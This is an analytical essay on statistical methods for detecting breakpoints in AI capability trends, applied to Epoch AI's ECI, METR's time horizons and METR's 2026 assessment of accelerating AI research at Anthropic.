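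Richard Quandt, also an economist, proposed using the largest F over all possible dates, but nobody knew how large that maximum tends to be by chance until Donald Andrews worked it out in 1993, three decades later. His sup-F test ("sup" is short for supremum, the highest value) compares the maximum with what the same search would produce in a series without a break. For two parameters, a large sample and a search that leaves out 15% of the data at each end, the 5% threshold rises from 3.0 to about 5.9.

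Andrews's thresholds don't apply directly to a trend line, because they assume that the explanatory variables have no trend, and here the explanatory variable is time itself. Analysts can instead use thresholds that other econometricians calculated for trends, or they can run a simulation. They generate many series without a break, search each one in the same way as the real series, and record how often the largest F is at least as high as the one from the real series.

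Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, applied such a search to a new test of how well AI models design experiments. A model proposes experiments on eight AI research tasks, a separate AI agent runs them, and the researchers compare the results with those of human experts. One measure, the compute multiplier, is the ratio of the computing time the expert needs to reach a given score to the time the model needs. The F statistic for this measure peaked at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, with a bootstrap p-value below 0.001. (A bootstrap repeats an analysis on many artificial datasets to show how much the result varies by chance.)

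Another measure in *TasteVal* compares the quality of the final results, regardless of computing time. Its F statistic peaked on the same date, at 7.2. That value would be significant in an ordinary Chow test for a date fixed in advance, and it also exceeds Andrews's large-sample threshold. But the bootstrap p-value was 0.12, so Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single trend line.

Analysts who look only at the slope ratio can also find an acceleration that isn't there. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a procedure that estimates the breakpoint and reports an acceleration if the slope ratio exceeds a threshold. When the researchers ran it on synthetic data without any acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. They recommend using the procedure to flag possible accelerations, which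 then need other evidence.

### Several breaks, and margins of error for their dates

A series may have more than one break, and searching for one at a time can mislead. If growth speeds up and later slows, a single break may fit poorly at either date. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed methods in 1998 and 2003 that estimate all the dates together.

Five breaks can be placed in 100 quarterly observations in more than 71 million ways, but the observations contain only 5,050 possible segments of consecutive quarters. Bai and Perron's algorithm calculates the squared error of each segment once, then uses these results to find the best combination. To decide how many breaks to keep, the analyst tests no break against one, then one against two, and so on, stopping when another break no longer improves the fit enough. The method also requires a minimum length for each segment. In a record series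 of 17 models, three breaks would leave about four models per line, so looking for several breaks makes more sense in long economic series than in most AI series.

Bai and Perron also provide confidence intervals for the dates. When a break shifts the series abruptly, the interval widens with the variance of the noise and narrows with the square of the size of the shift. Halving the shift therefore makes the interval about four times as wide. Observations far from the break help measure the growth rates before and after it, but once those rates are well known, more such observations hardly narrow the interval. A decade of extra data from before 2020 would do little to show whether a jump happened in June or September 2024.

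These formulas rely on large samples, so analysts of AI series usually estimate the date's uncertainty by bootstrapping. Epoch AI repeatedly built new datasets by picking models at random from the original data, with repeats allowed, then found the record models in each dataset and reran the breakpoint search. Its point estimate was 8 April 2024, but the middle 90% of the resampled breakpoints spanned 17 months, from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024.

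Jaffe and Sherburn's bootstrap placed the break for the compute multiplier on 11 December 2025 in 48% of draws. In another 20%, the break fell at the release of GPT-5.4, and in most of the rest it fell at the release of Claude Opus 4.7 or Claude Opus 4.5. They estimate that the multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since the break, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 5.0 months. When they fixed the break at 11 December, the interval narrowed to between 2.3 and 4.8 months. Treating an estimated date as known therefore makes the growth rate look more precise than it is.

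The two bootstraps measure different uncertainties, and neither interval includes both. Epoch AI resampled models, so its interval reflects how much the date depends on which models happened to come out. Jaffe and Sherburn resampled tasks and repeated runs of the same models, so theirs reflects how much the date depends on the test.

### Probabilities instead of a single date

Bayesian change-point methods return a probability for every possible date. The analyst starts with a prior probability for each date and multiplies it by how well a break at that date accounts for the data:

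P(τ | data) ∝ P(data | τ) × P(τ)

The term P(data | τ) averages over the slopes and noise levels that the data allow, so the date estimate includes the uncertainty about them. Suppose an analyst of the invented series initially considers each half-year date from year 1 to year 7 equally likely and has only vague expectations about the slopes. Year 4.5 then gets a probability of about 28%, year 5.5 gets 20%, and year 4, the true break, gets only 12%. The dates from year 3.5 to year 5.5 together get 85%.

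These figures contain more information than a best date with an interval. They show that the most likely date is probably wrong, and that probability peaks at two dates with a less likely date between them. The analyst can also include the options of no break or several breaks, and calculate a probability for each.

A Bayesian estimate of the break date depends on the prior. An analyst who believes that reasoning models changed the trend can put most of the prior probability on late 2024, and with few data points the result will mostly reflect that belief. Publishing the result under several priors lets readers see how much of it comes from the data. Bayesian methods also don't correct a wrong model of the series. If the series jumps but the model allows only a change in slope, the probabilities will cluster around the date where a change in slope fits best, even if that is far from the jump.

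### What weakens the estimates

AI record series are short, so small errors can move the estimated date. In the nine-point example, errors of one unit in three readings moved the best date by half a year. Points near the end of the series have an especially strong effect because they determine the slope of the second line. When Jaffe and Sherburn removed their two newest models, the share of bootstrap draws with a significant break fell to 82%, compared with at least 91% under every other change they tried.

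Successive errors also tend to be similar. If the leading model is unusually good for its date, the next record must be better still, so it is likely to lie above the trend too. The scores also share benchmarks, so a misjudged benchmark can shift the scores of several neighbouring models in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring errors, 17 points provide roughly as much information about an average as six independent ones. Several models in a row that lie above the trend by chance can then look like a new trend, and the standard formulas for the BIC and the F test will exaggerate the evidence for a break.

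A daily series makes the problem worse if the analyst counts each day as a new observation. If a break reduces the squared error by 5%, the first term of the BIC falls by 0.9 with 17 record models, far less than the penalty of 5.7 for a continuous bend. If the analyst spreads the same records over 700 days, the first term falls by 36, while the penalty rises only to 13. The break then seems well established, although the series contains no new models. For this reason, Epoch AI checks its daily series by removing blocks of consecutive days rather than single days.

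Uncertainty in the scores adds error that a regression on the central estimates leaves out. In the o1-mini example, one score could move a crossing by about six months. A better procedure re-estimates all the scores together in each bootstrap draw and then refits the lines, which preserves the relationships between the scores. Epoch AI did this in its September 2026 analysis, using 500 versions of the ECI to calculate intervals for its growth rates, but it had already divided the models into reasoning and non-reasoning.

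Hindsight is harder to correct for than a search over dates. Analysts know when ChatGPT and the first reasoning models came out, and they may choose a date, series or type of curve because it fits a familiar story. A sup-F test corrects for the search over dates within one series, but not for the other series and curves the analyst tried first.

An analyst who tests only a famous date can easily mistake a small improvement in fit for a historic break, so one safeguard is to test ordinary dates too. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026), a study of how AI innovation and the public response to it influence each other, did this for 2022. For each month, the researchers took the twelve months before and after it and measured how much splitting the data at that month improved the fit. Four of the months contained milestones, including the release of ChatGPT, and the other eight served as placebos. Splitting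 at February, a placebo month, improved the fit most, while the month of ChatGPT's release ranked 11th out of 12. The release did coincide with the largest shift in another of the study's measures, so it may still have mattered.

### Predicting models that the fit has not seen

An analyst can also compare curves by how well they predict data collected after they were fitted. Suppose someone had fitted the invented series using data through year 6. A single line predicts 19.7 for year 7 and 21.1 for year 8. The continuous two-slope model, with the best whole- or half-year break at year 3, predicts 20.9 and 22.9. The actual values are 23 and 26, so both forecasts are too low, but the two-slope model is closer. Adding those two readings moves its estimated break from year 3 to year 4.5, so a model can forecast better than its rival and still give the wrong date.

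Epoch AI compares curves using expanding-window cross-validation. It fits each curve to the earliest AI models, predicts the later ones, then adds one more observation to the fit and repeats. Its main measure is the typical error over the following six months, a period it chose before comparing the curves. The eight curves include a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with one possible break, and several smoothly accelerating curves. Following the noise in the earlier data doesn't help an overly flexible curve, because each curve is judged on models that weren't used to fit it.

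Epoch AI also repeats the comparison with individual observations removed. Any curve that beats the original winner in at least 5% of these trials stays on the list of best-performing curves. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test. The successive forecasts overlap, so one surprising model can affect many of them.

Short series often leave too few later models for such a comparison. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes an alternative to METR's exponential trend, built from S-shaped curves for basic and reasoning abilities. It measures fit by the squared error on the same models used to estimate the curves, citing the small number available. The S-shaped curves level off in the near future while METR's trend keeps rising, so their predictions differ most for models that neither was fitted to. The alternative also gives a date, 21 November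 2024, when the curve for basic abilities is steepest. That date marks the start of a slowdown in one component, and it exists only if the curve really is S-shaped.

Out-of-sample tests are least useful for a recent break, because the earlier data don't show it and there are few later models to test the new trend against. The tests also don't fully remove hindsight. Epoch AI included separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models among its candidates because reasoning models were well known by April 2026. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to include them.

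## Did AI capability speed up in 2024?

Capability scores rose faster from 2024 onwards than in 2023, but the size and starting month of the acceleration are less certain. In Epoch AI's first analysis, which covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, the best ECI score grew by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The same method gave a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

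Epoch AI checked the ECI result by resampling the data 2,000 times. The two-slope model scored better on the BIC than a single line in about 80% of the samples. The 90% interval for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one was 1.3 to 3.1, which is consistent with anything from a 30% increase in pace to roughly a tripling.

### The slow year after GPT-4

The earlier rate of 8.3 points a year averages a fast period and a slow one. In Epoch AI's table, the record rose from 104.0 in December 2021 to 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 17 points a year. Over the next thirteen months, it rose only 1.5 points.

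If the two lines don't have to meet, the best split of the 17 record models is just after GPT-4. The BIC then falls from 47.0 to 41.9, despite the extra parameter, and the slopes before and after the split are almost equal, at 14.6 and 16.0 points a year. On this reading, progress stalled for about a year after GPT-4 and then returned to roughly its old pace.

The early scores are too uncertain to settle this. Four of the five models on the first line came out within 14 weeks of each other, and the 90% interval for the oldest, DeepMind's Gopher, runs from 82 to 110. But the slow year still affects any claim about 2024, because an analyst who starts the series at GPT-4 compares the later pace with an unusually slow period.

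The April date also depends on one doubtful entry. The table behind it lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as setting a record of 132.3 in May 2024. In its September 2026 edition, Epoch AI separates two versions of that model and scores the May version at 127.2 and the September version at 132.7. The May version would not have set a record, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have set the next one in June. Making that one substitution and refitting moves the bend from 8 April to about 13 May.

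### Four measures and eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a broader test on four measures.

| Measure | What it covers | Earliest forecasts use data up to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, extended back to March 2022 | Many benchmarks | June 2024 | Acceleration |
| Logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon | Software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks | January 2024 | Acceleration |
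| Combined Math Index | Questions from several mathematics benchmarks | September 2024 | Acceleration |
| WeirdML V2 Index | Machine learning problems, with five attempts and no external tools | January 2025 | No acceleration found |

Five of the eight candidate curves accelerate smoothly: a line whose slope rises with the logarithm of time, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR's horizons were already in logarithms, so an exponential curve for that data means the doubling time keeps shrinking.

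Epoch AI fitted the curves to four versions of the data (record models, named releases and two daily series) and compared their forecasts for the following six months. On the three measures that accelerated, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. The broad conclusions held for all four versions, so more frequent releases alone don't explain the result.

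For each individual measure, several of the smooth curves also forecast well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The study also does not date the break independently, because sorting the models by type fixed the break at September 2024 in the best-performing curve.

A single straight line gave the best forecasts on WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for such restricted conditions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to detect a change in slope. The result is weak evidence against a general acceleration.

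### Doubling times and the tasks behind them

METR's results show a similar speed-up, but its size depends on the tasks used. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the task set and gave doubling times for three starting dates.

| Models since | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using original scores for models before 2023 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
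| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Later starting dates give shorter doubling times on both task sets. An abrupt speed-up in 2024 would produce this pattern, but so would smooth acceleration. The periods also overlap, because every row includes the models from 2024 onwards.

Most of the difference between the columns comes from changes to the tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR timed people on only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

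The revision lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The original GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Between those two models, the horizon doubled every 187 days on the original tasks and every 148 days on the revised ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different trend.

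METR did not test any model from before 2023 on the revised tasks, so a series back to 2019 has to join old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to new scores for GPT-4 and later models. The revised tasks lowered GPT-4's score by 35%, which makes growth look slower before 2023 and faster afterwards, and so exaggerates the acceleration.

A correction on 3 March 2026 had the opposite effect. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the statistical model had contained a penalty that made its success curves too shallow. The penalty tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made the trend slightly too steep. Removing it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

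A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or 29 days of progress at a doubling time of 89 days, which is too little to remove the acceleration. Poleg, who charts METR's results, lists fitted doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023, with data to April 2026. These figures also include newer models, so comparing them with the January figures does not isolate the effect of the correction.

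Most of the remaining modelling problems affect the newest models. For example, people's completion times are noisy, and the longest tasks probably take people less time than METR estimates. When METR tried to correct for this noise, 50% horizons changed little for models before Claude Opus 4.5. The correction therefore affects how steep the trend has been since late 2025, but not whether it accelerated in 2024.

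### April or October?

Epoch AI dates the breakpoint in METR's series to October 2024, but an independent analyst estimated an earlier date. The analyst fitted a line with one bend to the same kind of data, METR's record models, then refitted it thousands of times, leaving out a random fifth of the models each time. The median breakpoint was late April 2024, and half of the breakpoints fell between late February and early May 2024. The 5th to 95th percentile range ran from January 2023 to May 2024, which excludes October 2024.

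This range is probably too narrow because each draw kept 80% of the models, so the draws were very similar. For a simple average, this method would give only about half the true margin of error.

The long tail towards 2023 may reflect slow progress in the year after GPT-4, which also appears in METR's data. On the revised tasks, METR estimates a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version. Because that period has few models and little progress between them, removing one or two data points can shift the bend by many months.

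The horizon estimates are also noisy. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released fifteen months later. The overlap somewhat overstates the uncertainty in comparing them, because both models attempted the same tasks. An unusually easy task set would raise both scores, so the gap between them is more certain than either score. But the data are still too noisy to establish whether any speed-up began in April or October, especially when two reasonable analyses of them disagree by six months.

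### What changed in 2024?

The ECI record jumped 6.6 points in September 2024 with the release of o1-mini, so reasoning models explain that jump well. They explain a bend in April less well. But a fit that forces the trend lines before and after the bend to meet can date a jump too early, so the April estimate alone doesn't rule out reasoning models as the explanation.

A better test is to leave out the reasoning models and see whether the others sped up. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, they did:

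| Best non-reasoning model | Release | ECI | Gain since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 7.6 |

The record for non-reasoning models rose by 0.3 points in the year to February 2024 and by 11.1 points in the following year. Epoch AI's figure of 6 points a year for these models comes from a single straight line through both years, which hides the change. In the second year, they improved almost as fast as frontier reasoning models, which gained 14 points a year. The faster pace began before any reasoning model was on the market.

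The individual scores are uncertain, with 90% intervals of 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4 and 122.1 to 128.9 for Claude 3 Opus. If GPT-4's score is too high, progress in the slow year was faster than it appears. Even so, several non-reasoning models already lie on the faster line, so reasoning models are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

"Reasoning" also refers to several changes. Epoch AI notes that within a few months developers began using more computing power per answer, used more reinforcement learning, and released models that write out intermediate steps. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Developers could have used more of it on ordinary models before o1-mini came out. Some observers suspected that they had done so with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at programming for its time.

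We can't use the dates to test this explanation, because developers rarely publish when they adopted a method or how heavily they used it. Reinforcement learning could account for a break in either April or September. The dates do rule out one version of the explanation, that the break came from the first widespread use of an older form of reinforcement learning in which people rate a model's answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT used that method in January 2022, more than two years before the break.

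Better training data could also have contributed. In mid-2023, Microsoft researchers showed that small models trained on textbook-quality material could do unusually well at programming. Larger developers had time to apply similar ideas to models released in 2024. But data quality probably improved gradually, so it would better explain a bend spread over a year than a 6.6-point jump on one day.

The dates best fit an account in which non-reasoning models began improving faster in early 2024, for reasons nobody has isolated, and reasoning models added a jump in September. It is unclear how non-reasoning models would have progressed from there, because Epoch AI treats every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

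### A temporary boost?

A training method that starts small can improve results quickly for a while and then become too expensive to expand. Suppose a developer uses 0.1% as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for the rest of training. Expanding reinforcement learning a thousandfold would only double the total computing power used, but another thousandfold expansion would multiply the new total by about 500. If capability gains depend on repeated expansions like these, they should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total.

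On this view, the faster growth is temporary. Growth returns to its earlier rate in perhaps 2026 or 2027, leaving a one-time gain spread over two or three years. The same reasoning applies to computing power per answer, which developers can raise from a low base but must pay for every time someone uses the model.

The ECI showed no sign of such a slowdown up to June 2026, 21 months into the boost. On Epoch AI's scores, the record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A fading boost should have made the second rate lower. The argument could still be right about 2027, since it doesn't include an exact date for when the cheap expansion runs out.

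### Faster only where a computer can check the answer?

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. The three measures that accelerated focus on programming and mathematics, where such checks are often possible. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

The lack of acceleration on WeirdML is weak evidence for this, because a program can score its tasks too, by comparing a model's predictions with the correct answers. If progress on WeirdML really didn't accelerate, its limit of five attempts and its lack of tools are more likely reasons than any difficulty in checking the work.

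Evidence from outside these fields is thin. METR reports similar exponential trends in other domains, at very different levels of performance, but similar trends over several years don't show that all of them sped up in 2024. METR also found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests, but that finding concerns the level of performance, not how quickly it improved. Showing that the acceleration was narrow would require several years of scores on work that only people can judge, and Epoch AI's four measures don't include any.

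### A curve that levels off

A more radical alternative is that growth is not exponential at all. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 record models. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth in the horizon was already slowing toward a limit.

A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. Models released around June 2025 had horizons of roughly 100 minutes (91 minutes for o3 in April and 110 minutes for Grok 4 in July), which puts the ceiling at a little over three hours.

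Later results went well past it:

- Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks. METR had added it in December 2025, but the paper's data stopped at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model from the previous month with a horizon of under three hours. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was wide enough to include the ceiling, so this result alone was not decisive.
- Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 11 hours 59 minutes on the revised tasks. METR also tried leaving out the public tasks, correcting for noisy human times and using other success curves. The lowest of these combined estimates was 5 hours 9 minutes, still far above three hours.

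By May 2026, METR had added Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The fit was fragile for two reasons. First, it minimised squared errors in minutes, which gives recent models most of the influence. Missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10% adds more than six times as much squared error as predicting twice GPT-4's measured time. Second, the early part of a logistic curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. METR rejects such fits for this second reason.

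The June date marks the fastest growth measured in minutes, whereas Epoch AI's 2024 breakpoints are changes of slope on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a logistic curve slows from the start, and by the time growth in minutes peaks, its percentage growth rate has halved. If the hypothesis were right, doubling times would already have been lengthening in 2024 and 2025, but METR's estimates show them getting shorter.

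The second model in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which has separate curves for basic and reasoning abilities, has held up better than the first. It puts the steepest point of the reasoning curve in June 2026. Its forecasts stay close to METR's original exponential trend until about July 2026, so results from late 2025 can hardly distinguish the two. Both forecasts were too low for early 2026. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's 137 minutes, it would have been about four hours in February 2026, a third of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

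The second model levels off after that because its authors assumed that each technology follows an S-shaped curve and that no new breakthrough arrives. They present it as a plausible alternative and say that the data alone cannot rule out either view. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a reply to arguments of this kind, accepts that all exponential growth must eventually flatten. That doesn't tell us when the slowdown will come, and the one date given by the simple logistic curve proved wrong within months.

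## Did capability speed up again after October 2025?

On Anthropic's own index, its models improved about twice as fast in the year after October 2025 as they had before. The best public scores across all developers kept rising at roughly the pace they had followed since the 2024 acceleration. Both results can be right, because the index covers only Anthropic's models, includes unreleased ones and relies partly on private tests.

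### One model, two slope ratios

The first sign of a new acceleration was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic published slope ratios for its AECI scores, with the breakpoint placed at different earlier models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports two of these ratios. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the release dates and the later slopes.

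| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio | Days to Mythos Preview | Rise over those days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 134 | 10.6 |
| Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 61 | 11.3 |

Both fits cover nearly the same rise, about 11 points, but the second covers it in less than half as many days, so its slope is more than twice as steep. The size of the rise is also uncertain. Forecasting AI Futures read scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview off Anthropic's chart. Those scores imply a gain of 8 points in 61 days, or 48 points a year, which would make the second ratio about 3.

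A simple case shows how one point can have this effect. Suppose every model up to the breakpoint lies on a line that rises by b points a year, and the only later model lies x points above that line, d years after the breakpoint. The later slope is then b + x/d, and

slope ratio = 1 + x/(b·d)

The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one grows without limit as the breakpoint moves closer to the last model. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it put the old trend at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that trend. Placing the break at Opus 4.6, 0.167 years before Mythos Preview, gives a ratio of about 3.6. If the break is at Opus 4.5 instead, the later line includes Opus 4.6, which lowers its slope, and a least-squares fit gives a ratio of about 1.9. The example therefore comes close to Anthropic's first ratio and part of the way to its second, even though only one model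 in it departs from the old trend.

One model also can't show whether the series has jumped once or started to grow faster. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored only about 1 point above the old trend line, within its margin of error. It scored below Mythos Preview, so a series of record scores leaves it out, and Anthropic's slope ratio didn't change. But Opus 4.7 doesn't settle the question either, because the two models may not be comparable. According to leaked information, Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of models larger than the Opus class. If so, the Opus models had stayed on their old trend and a larger class had started from a higher level.

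Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the steeper slope would continue. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also thought it was too early to tell.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided a longer series by November. METR's staff examined the company's research from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal staff surveys, and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. thezvi quotes METR as saying that the interviews avoided particularly sensitive topics and that Anthropic withheld information in a small number of cases.

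METR's slope ratio of 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) covers a whole year, so Mythos Preview affects it much less. If scores had jumped by 5.8 points in April 2026 and otherwise kept rising by 13.6 points a year, a bend at October 2025, fitted a year later, would have a slope ratio of roughly 1.4 to 1.5, depending on when the other models appeared. That is at or just below the bottom of METR's interval. A lasting change in slope therefore fits the estimate better than a single jump, although a jump followed by a smaller speed-up would also fit.

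Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure is 1.9, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that it is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Model 2 scored only 1.5 AECI points above Mythos 5 in Anthropic's August risk report, as described by thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, so Models 3 and 4 probably account for most of the increase from 1.7 to 1.9. They are at the end of the series, where single points have the most influence on the slope.

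Most of the METR staff who worked on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This is their broader judgement, not a regression result, and its range is wider than the statistical interval because it also has to cover doubts about what the index measures.

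The comparison period starts in March 2024, so it leaves out the slow year after GPT-4, which would have lowered the baseline and made the acceleration look larger. Even so, METR lists three reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration: growth at Anthropic was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, the index focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress may have had causes other than AI.

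METR's estimate could also be too low. Some growth rates had risen further shortly before the assessment ended, and if the pace was still increasing in October 2026, an average over the preceding year would understate the rate that month. AECI growth has also at times understated growth in practical effects.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. METR is somewhat financially independent of Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to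 their models.

The result also went against what METR's team had expected. They had reasoned that AI progress has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so a marked speed-up would need some other input to grow very fast. Because they didn't expect an acceleration, they were probably less likely to read ambiguous data as evidence of one.

### The public index kept its pace

Epoch AI's public scores show almost no change in the rate of improvement over the same period. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model in September 2026, scored 167 according to Epoch AI's page from that month. The gain was about 16 points a year, compared with 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, a ratio of about 1.1.

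A doubling of the industry's pace should have been visible by the time Astra came out. If the public record had risen by 14.8 points a year until October 2025 and 1.9 times as fast after that, it would have reached about 178 by Astra's release, 11 points above Astra's score. At 1.5 times, the bottom of METR's interval, it would have reached about 173, 6 points above Astra's score. Public scores can be off by a few points, but an error of 11 points would be much larger than the margins Epoch AI gives for most recent models.

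Ramez Naam, who also disputes extrapolations of METR's time horizons, argues that capability rose but did not start growing faster. He used a Claude model to help convert Anthropic's scores to the public scale, where Mythos Preview looked less exceptional. Forecasting AI Futures did not verify the conversion and noticed that the score for Claude 3 Opus didn't match the public one.

A more basic problem with using such a conversion against the slope ratio is that stretching a scale or moving its zero point doesn't change the ratio of two slopes. A conversion can reduce the measured acceleration only if it compresses high scores more than low ones, and that would need its own justification. Comparing Anthropic's models with the best models from every company can show that Mythos Preview was on the industry's trend, but not that Anthropic's own trend was unchanged.

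Naam's reading fits the public record well, because it had no bend in late 2025 and Astra can be explained without one. The AECI is harder to reconcile with his account, since a single step in April 2026 would leave a ratio near the bottom of METR's interval.

### Catching up, private tests and unreleased models

If Anthropic's earlier pace matched the industry's, a year at 1.9 times that pace would gain it 0.9 years of progress on the frontier, or about 13 ECI points. Anthropic must then have started the year that far behind the frontier, finished it that far ahead, or used an index that shows more progress than the public one.

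Anthropic did have some catching up to do, at least on public scores. Epoch AI gives Anthropic's best model of October 2024, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a score of 134.3. OpenAI's o1, released that December, scored about 8 points higher. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record. But a gap of 8 points is smaller than 13, and Anthropic was no longer behind on every measure when the supposed break began, since its Opus 4.5 had a longer estimated time horizon in November 2025 than OpenAI's best model of that month. Catching up may explain part of the higher ratio, but probably not all of it.

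The private tests could explain more. Anthropic adds its own benchmarks to the AECI, and a company may, without cheating, train its models for the abilities its own tests measure. If Anthropic's engineers care most about programming and AI research, they will improve those skills first and write tests for them. METR's warning about easily checked tasks suggests a similar explanation, because reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. But Epoch AI's index also includes many tests of this kind, so the difference has to come from the particular mix of tests.

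A direct test would be to score the same Anthropic models, dated the same way, on both indices. If the public benchmarks also gave a ratio near 1.9, the disagreement would come from comparing one company with the whole industry. If they gave a ratio near 1, it would come from the private benchmarks.

Unreleased models explain only part of the difference between Anthropic's index and public ones. A public index can't include them, but a constant delay between training and release shifts a series later without changing its slope. A jump in April should have reached public scores by September unless Anthropic held its strongest models back for longer than before. The speed-up of 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 system card also shows that most of the acceleration on Anthropic's index was there before METR added the newest models.

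Mixing two kinds of date could make recent growth look faster than it was. Suppose a series dates older models by their release and the newest by the end of training, two months before release. Then 14 months of progress would appear to take 12, giving a slope ratio of about 1.2 even if growth had been steady. This error could raise a smaller ratio to 1.9, but it couldn't produce a doubling on its own.

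No outside group has examined another developer's progress the way METR examined Anthropic's, so OpenAI or Google may have made faster internal progress that had not yet reached the public index. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how its models' pretraining perplexity had improved over time and called on other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If several companies published it on comparable text, analysts could look for a shared break in the trend without relying on benchmarks, although better text prediction is only part of what makes a model capable.

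For now, the evidence supports a faster pace at Anthropic on well-specified tasks. It doesn't support a doubling across the industry.

### Did AI cause the speed-up?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Anthropic used more compute than before, but growing compute was already part of the old trend. If a company quadruples its training compute every year and each quadrupling adds 15 points, its score rises in a straight line by 15 points a year. For compute to double that slope, it would have to grow sixteenfold a year.

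Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might also have started the acceleration. METR thinks these could not explain why it had lasted so long, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR's best guess is that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, though it is very uncertain about that number. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the estimate.

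METR thinks other causes probably played a large part at the start, in late 2025. This agrees with Anthropic's April account of Mythos Preview. After interviewing the people responsible, the company was confident that the gains it could identify came from human research without significant help from AI, though it kept the details secret. The cause of the faster growth may therefore have changed during the year even if the growth rate did not, so a breakpoint of October 2025 would not show when AI began to drive Anthropic's progress.

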